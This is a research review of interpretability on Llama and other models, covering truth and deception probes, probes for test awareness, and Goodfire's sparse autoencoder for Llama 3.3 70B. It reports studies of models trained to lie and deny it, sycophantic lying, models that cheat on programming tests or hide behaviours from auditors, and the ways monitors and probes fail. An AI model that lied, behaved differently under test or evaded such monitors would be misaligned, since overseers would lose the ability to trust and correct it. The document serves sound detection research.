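Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The models are now obsolete, but much of the later work on truth probes reuses the study's datasets and methods. Some earlier truth probes failed when a statement contained the word "not", which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

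Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short, unambiguous statements that varied in topic and structure. One set is about which countries cities are in ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another is about translations of Spanish words, and two compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). Other sets contain negated versions of the city and translation statements, or pairs of city statements joined with "and" or "or".

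The main alternative explanation was that a probe detects probable text rather than true text. Negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although "France" makes the statement false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for ordinary city statements and −0.63 for negated ones. As another control, the researchers generated 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending with either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token.

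To find where the models hold information about a statement's truth, the researchers patched activations from a true statement into a prompt that ends with a false one. In the 7B and 13B models, patching at the full stop after the statement strongly moved the verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". In the 70B model, it did so for statements about cities but not for translations, so the location of this information may change with model size.

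The three models differ most clearly on the number comparisons. In the 7B model, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contains "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more abstract concepts. A less abstract concept, such as "these two things are closely associated", would correlate with truth in statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in statements like "Paris is not in France", so it would separate true from false in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements.

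Probes also transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on the number comparisons classified more than 95% of the translations correctly. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets, so the truth probes were not simply detecting how likely the text was.

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, with a simpler method they call mass-mean probing. It takes the difference between the average activation for true statements and the average for false ones:

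θ = μ_true − μ_false

They showed the model two labelled translations and a third without a label, and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over many statements. The effect of adding the direction to false statements is

effect = (D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means the verdicts did not change, and 1 means the model judged false statements as it normally judges true ones. For the reverse test, the researchers subtracted the direction from true statements.

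| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
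| Both number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The true/false training sets contain no translations, yet their directions shifted the 70B model's true/false judgments of translations by more than half of the full distance in every case. This is good evidence that the model uses something general. Training on likely and unlikely text (last row) does not produce an accurate truth probe, but the resulting mass-mean direction still had an effect of 0.68, perhaps because true translations are also highly probable. A direction can therefore pass the causal test without representing truth. All the statements are uncontroversial, so the experiments cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

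### Negation, layers and kinds of truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation, based on a one-layer toy transformer, for why a model trained only to predict text would track truth. If true statements tend to appear next to other true statements, and false ones next to false ones, tracking truth helps to predict what comes next. The toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements linearly.

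Later studies of real models partly confirm that truth directions become more general in better models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. The probes beat chance on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B.

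The threshold for success here is low, since anything above 0.5 counts. The models' order also follows general capability rather than size, because Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger Llama 2 13B.

The choice of layer complicates comparisons between small and large models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple city statements were nearly perfect on similar statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, meaning that in almost every pair of a true and a false statement, they scored the false one higher. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. For arithmetic and counting, probes could detect truth only in later layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression through the layers of LLaMA-2-13B.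 An apparent difference between a small and a large model at one layer may therefore partly reflect how far each has processed the statement by then.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the most varied test at 70 billion parameters. They probed layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B with statements that are true or false by definition, in fact, by logic, within a work of fiction or ethically. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others, but all of these probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

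One was sycophantic lying, in which the model answers a science question and then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectations and counts as the lie. The second test is debatable because a probe for literal truth should fail it. The first is harder to dismiss because the model changes an answer it had reached without pressure.

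A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, so Llama 3.3 70B has a direction that covers all these cases, but training on one kind of truth does not find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist. They also found that further training makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like the other kinds. The AUROC of probes trained on four kinds of truth and tested on sycophantic lying fell from 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model to 0.62 in the chat version.

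### Deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B

A truth probe detects whether a statement is true, while a deception probe is meant to detect whether the model is trying to mislead. The best-known deception probe comes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained it on Llama 3.3 70B for *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that each training pair presents the same factual statement as the model's response to two different instructions. One instruction tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person.

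The statement stops before completing the fact, for example at "The blue whale is the", so nothing in the response is true or false yet. The probe can therefore distinguish the two cases only by the instruction's effect on the activations. It is a logistic regression on the residual stream, and its score for a whole answer is the average of the token scores.

Apollo tested the probe on situations quite unlike these facts, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC was above 0.96 on such datasets. Apollo also tried difference-of-means directions and sparse autoencoder features, but logistic regression worked best, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

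AUROC measures only the ranking of answers, but a monitor also needs a threshold. Apollo set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, and reported that it then caught at least 96% of lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code did not match the described method. The code took the threshold from the scores of single tokens, pooled over all chat answers, instead of from each answer's average score. With the threshold set as described, the share of lies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low and flagged more than 1% of chat answers. This error does not affect the AUROC.

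The probe also flagged some honest answers. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which such probes often marked fiction and role-play as deceptive. These probes may partly detect whether a model is stating facts or making things up.

The probe's performance also depends heavily on the wording of the two instructions used to train it. Natarajan and colleagues trained many probes on Llama 3.3 70B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 71.0% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 5.8% for the layer, 4.5% for the facts and 0.3% for the tokens. A single AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how readable deception is in a model unless one also knows which prompts the researchers used.

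More detailed results from Gemma 2 9B show how much a poor choice of instructions can hurt a probe's performance. With Apollo's instructions, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689, and on one in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows, it was 0.374, worse than chance. Using the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Either the model's activations contain the information and probes trained on the usual data miss it, or the probes trained on each dataset rely on that dataset's quirks.

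### Harder tests, up to a trillion parameters

Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe of Apollo's type on each of 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, to confirm that it had the relevant knowledge, and then gave it 64 different instructions to be honest and 64 to lie. They also tested their own probe, for which they asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and read the activations at the token where it answered yes or no.

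The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers classified as honest. Random guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows results for a language model that reads the whole transcript, including any reasoning trace, and judges whether the answer is a lie. The capability scores come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

| Model | Capability score | Apollo's probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Judge reading the text |
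|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Across all the models, every detector tended to do better on more capable ones, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Parameter count is a poor guide to how well a detector works. For example, Apollo's probe works better on Qwen3.5 4B than on Kimi K2.6, which has 1 trillion parameters. More capable models may represent lying more clearly, but they may also just be more consistent in following the instruction to lie, which would make the labels more accurate.

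Unlike most of the other models tested, Llama 3.3 70B, which is used in much of the research on deception probes, writes no reasoning trace. The judge barely beat chance on it, so the probe provides information that the text does not. On Kimi K2.6, reading the reasoning trace worked far better than either probe. But none of the models was told to hide its lie from the judge in its reasoning, so this advantage could shrink in a model that tries to.

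Llama 3.1 405B is not among the 31 models. Prakash and colleagues included it in their belief-tracking study, but their evidence comes from patching activations, not from trained probes.

The models told all of these lies because they were instructed to. A monitor would also have to catch models that have learned to lie during training, and Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One assumes the user is female, reasons about this in its reasoning trace and uses feminine forms when it translates into French. If the user asks, it denies having any information about their gender.

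On these models, the median balanced accuracy of Apollo's probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and that of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so their scores carried some information about lying, but a threshold set on ordinary chat classified the answers poorly. The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers merely instructed an ordinary Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, Apollo's probe was still at chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85. Apparently, Apollo's probe does not detect this kind of lie, and the "Did you lie?" probe lost accuracy because of the training.

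This study has no equally careful test of trained lying on Llama 3.3 70B. Other teams have trained that model to hide behaviours, but Cooney and colleagues doubt that the results count as lying, because a model might learn to deny something without representing it as true. Llama 3.3 70B is also unreliable when asked about itself. Without any special training, it claimed to have hidden behaviours it did not have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models. This makes it hard to tell when a denial from a trained version is a lie.

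### Probes for test awareness

If a model can distinguish a safety test from ordinary use, it may behave better in the test, making the result misleading. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes a probe for this distinction in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained it on contrasting prompts, some from an existing test of situational awareness and some written by another language model. To check that the probe generalises, they applied it to benchmark questions and real user requests, then to four datasets that test models for deception. The experiments took only about 40 GPU-hours, which shows how little compute probing needs at this size compared with circuit analysis.

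*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to separate questions in three benchmarks from real conversations. The best AUROC was above 0.7 in each of the six open models tested. The models hardly ever mentioned being tested. When a language model rated their answers from 0 to 3 for signs of test awareness, at least 93.9% scored 0. The probe scores were almost unrelated to these ratings, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer.

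A probe could thus detect test awareness that a model does not express. It could also separate benchmark questions, such as maths problems for schoolchildren, from real conversations by their style and subject, without any concept of a test. The distinction was already present in the base version of Olmo 3, before any training as an assistant, which fits both explanations. Steering gives stronger evidence that the probe detects test awareness. Adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the average rating for test awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points, and a direction that represented only the style of exam questions would not obviously make a model talk about being tested.

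### Reading a property and using it

Like any probe, one that detects lies accurately may rely on information the model does not use. Joshi and colleagues illustrate one reason with refusals. Activations in one layer may predict that a model will refuse a request because another concept, represented in an earlier layer, affects both those activations and the refusal.

Control tests can rule out some other explanations for a probe's success. Bao and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes could not have created the truth direction. Another control is to shuffle the labels before training the probe, which should leave it with nothing to learn.

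A stricter control removes the part of a probe's signal that is already available from the model's output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which measures how badly the model predicts the text at that point. In GPT-2, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.514 with the loss, which fell to 0.289 after controlling for the model's confidence in its most likely token and the length of the activation vector. Across 14 models, such controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average.

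Testing whether the model uses a property that a probe can read takes an intervention such as steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, probes with similar accuracy had very different effects when used to intervene. Logistic regression and mass-mean probes classified the translations about equally well, but when trained on cities, the logistic regression probe had an effect of 0.13 on false statements, compared with 0.77 for the mass-mean probe. The difference was much smaller in the 70B model.

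Work on Llama 3.1 8B also distinguishes detection from steering. Ying and colleagues steered the model along their truth directions and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer to a factual question relative to a wrong one. Most of the specialised directions raised it slightly, while the general direction, which is good at detecting falsehoods of all kinds, lowered it slightly. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and difference-of-means was better for steering it, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection. Neither team ran its steering test on a 70B model.

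In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, even a successful intervention shows only that a change at this point alters the output under the tested conditions. The direction may still not be the model's mechanism for the behaviour.

A probe that detects only a signal accompanying deception can still serve as a warning system, provided that the signal also accompanies deception in the situations that matter. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors could contribute to audits in this way. They think current probes are far from achieving a more ambitious aim, which is to establish with high confidence what a model believes, for example that it has no hidden goal.

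### Whether readability rises with size

Several of these studies suggest that probes work better on larger models. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found in *Caught in the Act* that probes for deceptive arguments were no more accurate than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% accurate in those above 7 billion, and more than 90% accurate in versions trained to reason. The reasoning versions are no larger than the others, so here too something other than size affects accuracy.

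Carmichael gives the clearest counterexample. The study measures how well a probe detects where a model's errors are worse than its confidence suggests, using the probe's correlation with loss after controls. In the Pythia family, this correlation was 0.105 at 410 million parameters, 0.246 at 1 billion, 0.106 at 1.4 billion and 0.238 at 12 billion. The two low-scoring sizes are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. A second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on a version of the data without duplicates, scored 0.100.

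Training had removed the signal from the low-scoring models. Weak probes don't explain the low scores, because nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones and no layer of these models gave a good result. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 0.314 early in training, but the signal then faded while the model continued to get better at predicting text. By the end, it predicted text better than the 1-billion-parameter model, which had kept its signal.

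In Llama, the correlation was 0.286 at 1 billion parameters but only 0.091 at 3 billion and 0.093 at 8 billion. Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length as Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation of 0.313. In Qwen2.5, the signal persisted at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Carmichael attributes the loss to the combination of architecture and training recipe. The Pythia results fit this explanation, but they come from one unusual combination of depth and number of attention heads, and the learning rate and batch size also varied with model size. The evidence against a steady rise with size is stronger than the evidence for this cause.

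The lost signal concerns errors in next-token prediction, not truth or deception, and probes can still read other properties in a model that has lost it. Bao and colleagues perfectly separated true from false statements about animals in Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost none of the signal. Researchers therefore have to test each property in each model they want to monitor. Carmichael tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the study cannot show whether Llama 3.3 70B has kept the signal or lost it as smaller Llama models did.

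## Sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.3 70B

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels, but researchers then have to work out what its features represent. Goodfire trained an SAE on Llama 3.3 70B in late 2024 and released its weights in January 2025. At least seven papers by outside teams have used it since, so its strengths and weaknesses are fairly well known.

### One layer and 65,536 features

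The SAE reads the residual stream at layer 50 of 80. On average, 121 features are active per token, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The SAE for Llama 3.1 8B reads layer 19 of 32 and averages 91 active features.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the dictionary size as 65,536 features, eight times the number of entries in the residual-stream vector. The size of the released file confirms this. The download page, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, lists 4.3 GB of weights at four bytes each. The encoder and the decoder both need one weight for every combination of a feature and a vector entry:

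2 × 65,536 × 8,192 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.3 × 10⁹ bytes = 4.3 GB

A single-layer SAE shows the model's computation at only one stage. When Prakash and colleagues traced beliefs in Llama 3 70B, the last token at layer 50 held the ordering ID of the right drink but not its name. If Llama 3.3 70B works the same way, an SAE at this layer might show "first drink" at that token but not the word "beer", which appears a few layers later. Researchers also cannot use one layer to trace how earlier features produce later ones, so this SAE cannot reveal a circuit.

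Covering more layers takes more compute. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) uses SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 70B, but each SAE has only 8,192 features, no more than the number of entries in the activation vector. Newer sets of SAEs cover several layers with larger dictionaries, but for smaller models. For example, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses SAEs for four layers each of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B.

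The training text also limits what the SAE can find. Goodfire recorded Llama's activations on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations between people and chatbots. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Goodfire's earlier work on Llama 3 8B, which tried other data. Features from web text were interesting but less useful for chat. Goodfire suspects that many features that control the style of an answer are active on the special tokens that structure a chat, which web text lacks. Mixing chat with other text gave more varied features, but far more of them were dead (never active), and many of the rest seemed less suitable for steering.

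Concepts that rarely come up in chats may have no feature in the SAE, even if Llama represents them. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the SAE was better at finding texts with a given property among chat answers, reasoning traces and general documents than among biology abstracts and short stories. The feature labels may explain part of this difference, because new labels based on chats and general documents improved results on similar texts.

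### The feature map and its labels

Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* plots the features on a two-dimensional map, with similar features close together. Some clusters concern biomedical knowledge, physics, programming or cognitive biases. Others concern the sounds and letters of words, or the ways names appear in text, such as placeholders and citations. Goodfire found this range surprisingly broad for an SAE trained only on chats. Features for formatting tokens and for text that recurs in every chat lie apart from the rest, perhaps because activations on these tokens are unusually large or because the model has memorised the text.

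The map shows that the method works on a 70-billion-parameter model and yields features that look interpretable. It is weaker evidence that the features are as interpretable as those in small models, because Goodfire did not score them in its post the way Cunningham and colleagues did. Goodfire also had not checked whether features for closely related behaviours have different effects.

Goodfire labeled features with broadly the same method it used for Llama 3 8B. It collected passages on which a feature was active, both strongly and weakly, and asked Claude what they had in common. It scored each label by testing whether the label was enough to tell a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. In a harder test, a language model had to pick the right passage from four, where the other three came from features with similar labels.

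Both tests check when a feature is active, but not how it affects the output. Labels can also be misleading for the most influential features, which are often active on punctuation or special tokens. Claude tends to describe these features in terms of the token, although the information about earlier text that the model stores at that token may be what matters.

### Pirate speech and lost facts

An SAE's reconstruction ĥ differs from the real activation h by an error ε = h − ĥ. When Goodfire steers a model, it changes the value of a feature i from zᵢ to z̃ᵢ and adds the error back:

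h̃ = ĥ + (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ) dᵢ + ε = h + (z̃ᵢ − zᵢ) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction. The result is ordinary steering along dᵢ, and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through unchanged, so an SAE can be useful for steering even if it reconstructs poorly.

Goodfire tested steering with behaviours such as talking like a pirate or sounding melancholy. The prompts included greetings, creative writing and factual questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the answers from 0 to 10 for coherence and relevance. Such scores can miss factual errors. In one demonstration, Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a pirate feature. A few pirate expressions appeared at a strength of 0.4, and the style changed completely at about 0.5. Most factual claims were still correct at 0.6, but many were wrong at 1 and all were wrong at 1.4. Claude still gave the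 answer at 1.4 a high score, presumably because Goodfire had not asked it to check facts.

Steering also works unevenly. In Llama 3 8B, some features changed the output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little effect. Goodfire suspects that some features are spread over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them. Preventing a behaviour often required suppressing several similar features, but strengthening one was usually enough to produce it.

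In Goodfire's experience, an SAE that is good for steering is less suitable for classifying text. Steering works best with a smaller, sparser dictionary near the middle of the model, while classification probably benefits from a larger dictionary at an early or late layer, depending on the task. This may be because a large dictionary splits a concept into many specific features, which helps distinguish texts but leaves each feature with less influence. Goodfire published no measurements of this trade-off at 70 billion parameters. If this SAE classifies text poorly in the comparisons with probes below, an SAE built for classification might still do better.

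How much of the model's computation the SAE captures is also unclear. In its work on Llama 3 8B, Goodfire measured this as

fidelity = (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE the loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, and L_zero the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than zeros scores 1. Neither of Goodfire's posts about the 70B SAE gives its fidelity, so there is no counterpart to the figure that Sharkey and colleagues report for GPT-4. Goodfire says only that the SAE captures a fraction of the computation. It blames the limited training data and the incomplete reconstructions of SAEs in general, which early evidence suggests more scale alone will not fix.

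### Features removed before release

Goodfire removed harmful features, mostly related to graphic descriptions of crime, before it released the SAEs. These and dead features together made up about 30% of the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B.

This difference is little evidence about the effect of scale, because the figures combine harmful features with dead ones. The number of harmful features depends on what Goodfire considered harmful, and the number of dead ones depends on the training data and settings. Both SAEs were trained on the same chats, so the difference seems more likely to come from dead features than from harmful ones, but Goodfire gives no breakdown. Even if most of the removed features were dead, the difference would show only that one SAE used a larger share of its dictionary than the other.

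The 3.5% figure corresponds to about 2,300 features, but Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536, leaving about 4,000 unlabeled. A missing label therefore doesn't prove that Goodfire removed the feature. The removals matter for safety research because the public SAE lacks some features an auditor might want to look for. Goodfire offered safety researchers access to the removed features on request.

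### Features labelled "deception"

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used this SAE to study whether a language model says it is conscious. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and steered it with features whose labels mention deception or roleplay.

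In each trial, they picked two to four of these features at random and either suppressed them all or amplified them all. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification. Without the self-referential instruction, neither kind of steering produced such claims. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were roleplay, amplifying roleplay features should have made them more common. They suggest the denials may be the roleplay instead, but say their evidence does not establish that any model is conscious.

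To test whether the features affect honesty in general, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama scored 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification. Both scores come from steered versions of the model, so the lower score may be a result of amplification damaging the model's answers, as strong steering did in the pirate example, rather than the model lying.

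Llama's training could also explain the result. Developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and suppressing these features might weaken that training. Berg and colleagues found little change in how the model responded to violent, sexual and other sensitive prompts, which is evidence that suppression doesn't loosen its restrictions in general. They accept that it could still have a more specific effect on the model's training, and that the model may imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as roleplay.

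In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) used SAEs for Llama 8B and 70B and for Gemma to study models in situations where lying helped them reach a goal. Features automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active when the models lied, and steering more than 100 of these features failed to prevent lying. In a separate test on insider trading, the overall pattern of feature activity, without the labels, did separate deceptive from compliant answers. DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary.

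The two papers used different tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. Steering a feature can change an answer even if the feature is not normally active when the model lies. But if a "deception" feature is mostly active on text about deception, its effect on claims of consciousness is poor evidence about whether those claims are honest.

### Recovery from irrelevant steering

Llama 3.3 70B sometimes resists steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday subjects, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature. In one example, Llama began to write about standing, sitting and lying down before writing that it had made a mistake and returning to probability.

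With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. The last attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all responses, compared with less than 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues cannot tell whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. The steering layer may also matter. The SAE comes from layer 50, but they added its directions at layer 33 because this gave better results. Layer 33 is 41% of the way through Llama 3.3 70B, whereas they steered Llama 3.1 8B 59% of the way through, so the larger model had a greater share of its layers left to recover. The directions still had their intended effect 17 layers earlier, which suggests that the model uses similar directions for the same concepts across many layers.

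To find features that contribute to the restarts, the researchers compared feature activity on correct and mismatched question-answer pairs and found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features did not reduce it. Most restarts therefore still occurred without the 26 features. About half of the features were more active on mismatched pairs and half on correct ones, and some of their labels related more to conversation structure than to going off topic.

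The model can restart an answer without monitoring its own activations, because reading the off-topic text can be enough. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. But the steered model's text improved more than twice as much after a correction as it did when the researchers gave it an on-topic opening of the same length, so the on-topic text it had just written explains only about half of its recovery.

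### Comparisons with prompting and probes

Critics of SAEs often argue, mostly from results on small models, that prompting is better for steering and simple probes are better for classification. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues from results on Gemma models that SAEs can outperform simple baselines for steering, so the question of steering remains open even for smaller models.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared feature steering with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without that behaviour, and chooses SAE features and strengths to match. They tested 14 behaviours on 171 MMLU questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for the behaviour and for coherence.

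| Model | Method | Behaviour (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
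| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did but reduced accuracy at both sizes. The loss was smaller in the 70B model, although steering it to be motivational still reduced its accuracy to 36.3%. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, that this automatic way of choosing features and steering strengths substantially reduces accuracy at 70 billion parameters. Prompting preserved the 70B model's accuracy, but it also barely changed the model's behaviour, raising the behaviour score by only 0.02. A fair test would compare the two methods at settings that change behaviour by the same amount, for example with weaker steering or a more forceful prompt.

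The closest comparison between SAE features and probes at this size is Apollo's work on deception in Llama 3.3 70B, in which logistic regression did better than SAE features. Goodfire lists Apollo among the early users of its hosted SAEs. The result agrees with criticism of SAEs from work on smaller models, but it covers only deception, and a comparison across many kinds of labelled data still seems to be missing at 70B.

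SAEs compare better with other methods when researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. Jiang and colleagues ran text from any source through Llama 3.3 70B and its SAE, recorded which features were active in each document, and compared sets of documents by looking for features that were more common in one set. This method found larger differences between chat models' answers than asking a language model did, and cost between an eighth and half as much. For example, it found that Grok 4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

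The method also found an odd pattern in the training data of Tulu 3, a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Features for mathematics and lists in the questions tended to occur with a feature for hope in the answers. The phrase "I hope it is correct" caused the pattern, and tests on new questions showed that Tulu 3 had learned to use it. A language model that searched the same data did not find the pattern. The SAE is clearly useful here for analyzing text, but this use doesn't show how Llama works.

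### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an auditor can find a model's hidden behaviour without being told what it is. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times per model with each tool.

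With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continues as plain text. The SAE tool showed the agent the most active features on 50 prompts, after removing features that seemed to be noise. It helped little with any type of model.

The one clear exception was a model sceptical of AI regulation, on which chat alone succeeded in 1 run out of 16 and adding the SAE raised this to 8. Features for regulation and AI governance led the agent to ask about AI policy. But three other tools succeeded in 14 or 15 runs on the same model. On a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent never asked the right follow-up questions.

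Some of the SAE's weakness may therefore come from the agent, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same features. Goodfire also trained the SAE on the original Llama, so it may lack features for things the model learned later. However, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours added by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

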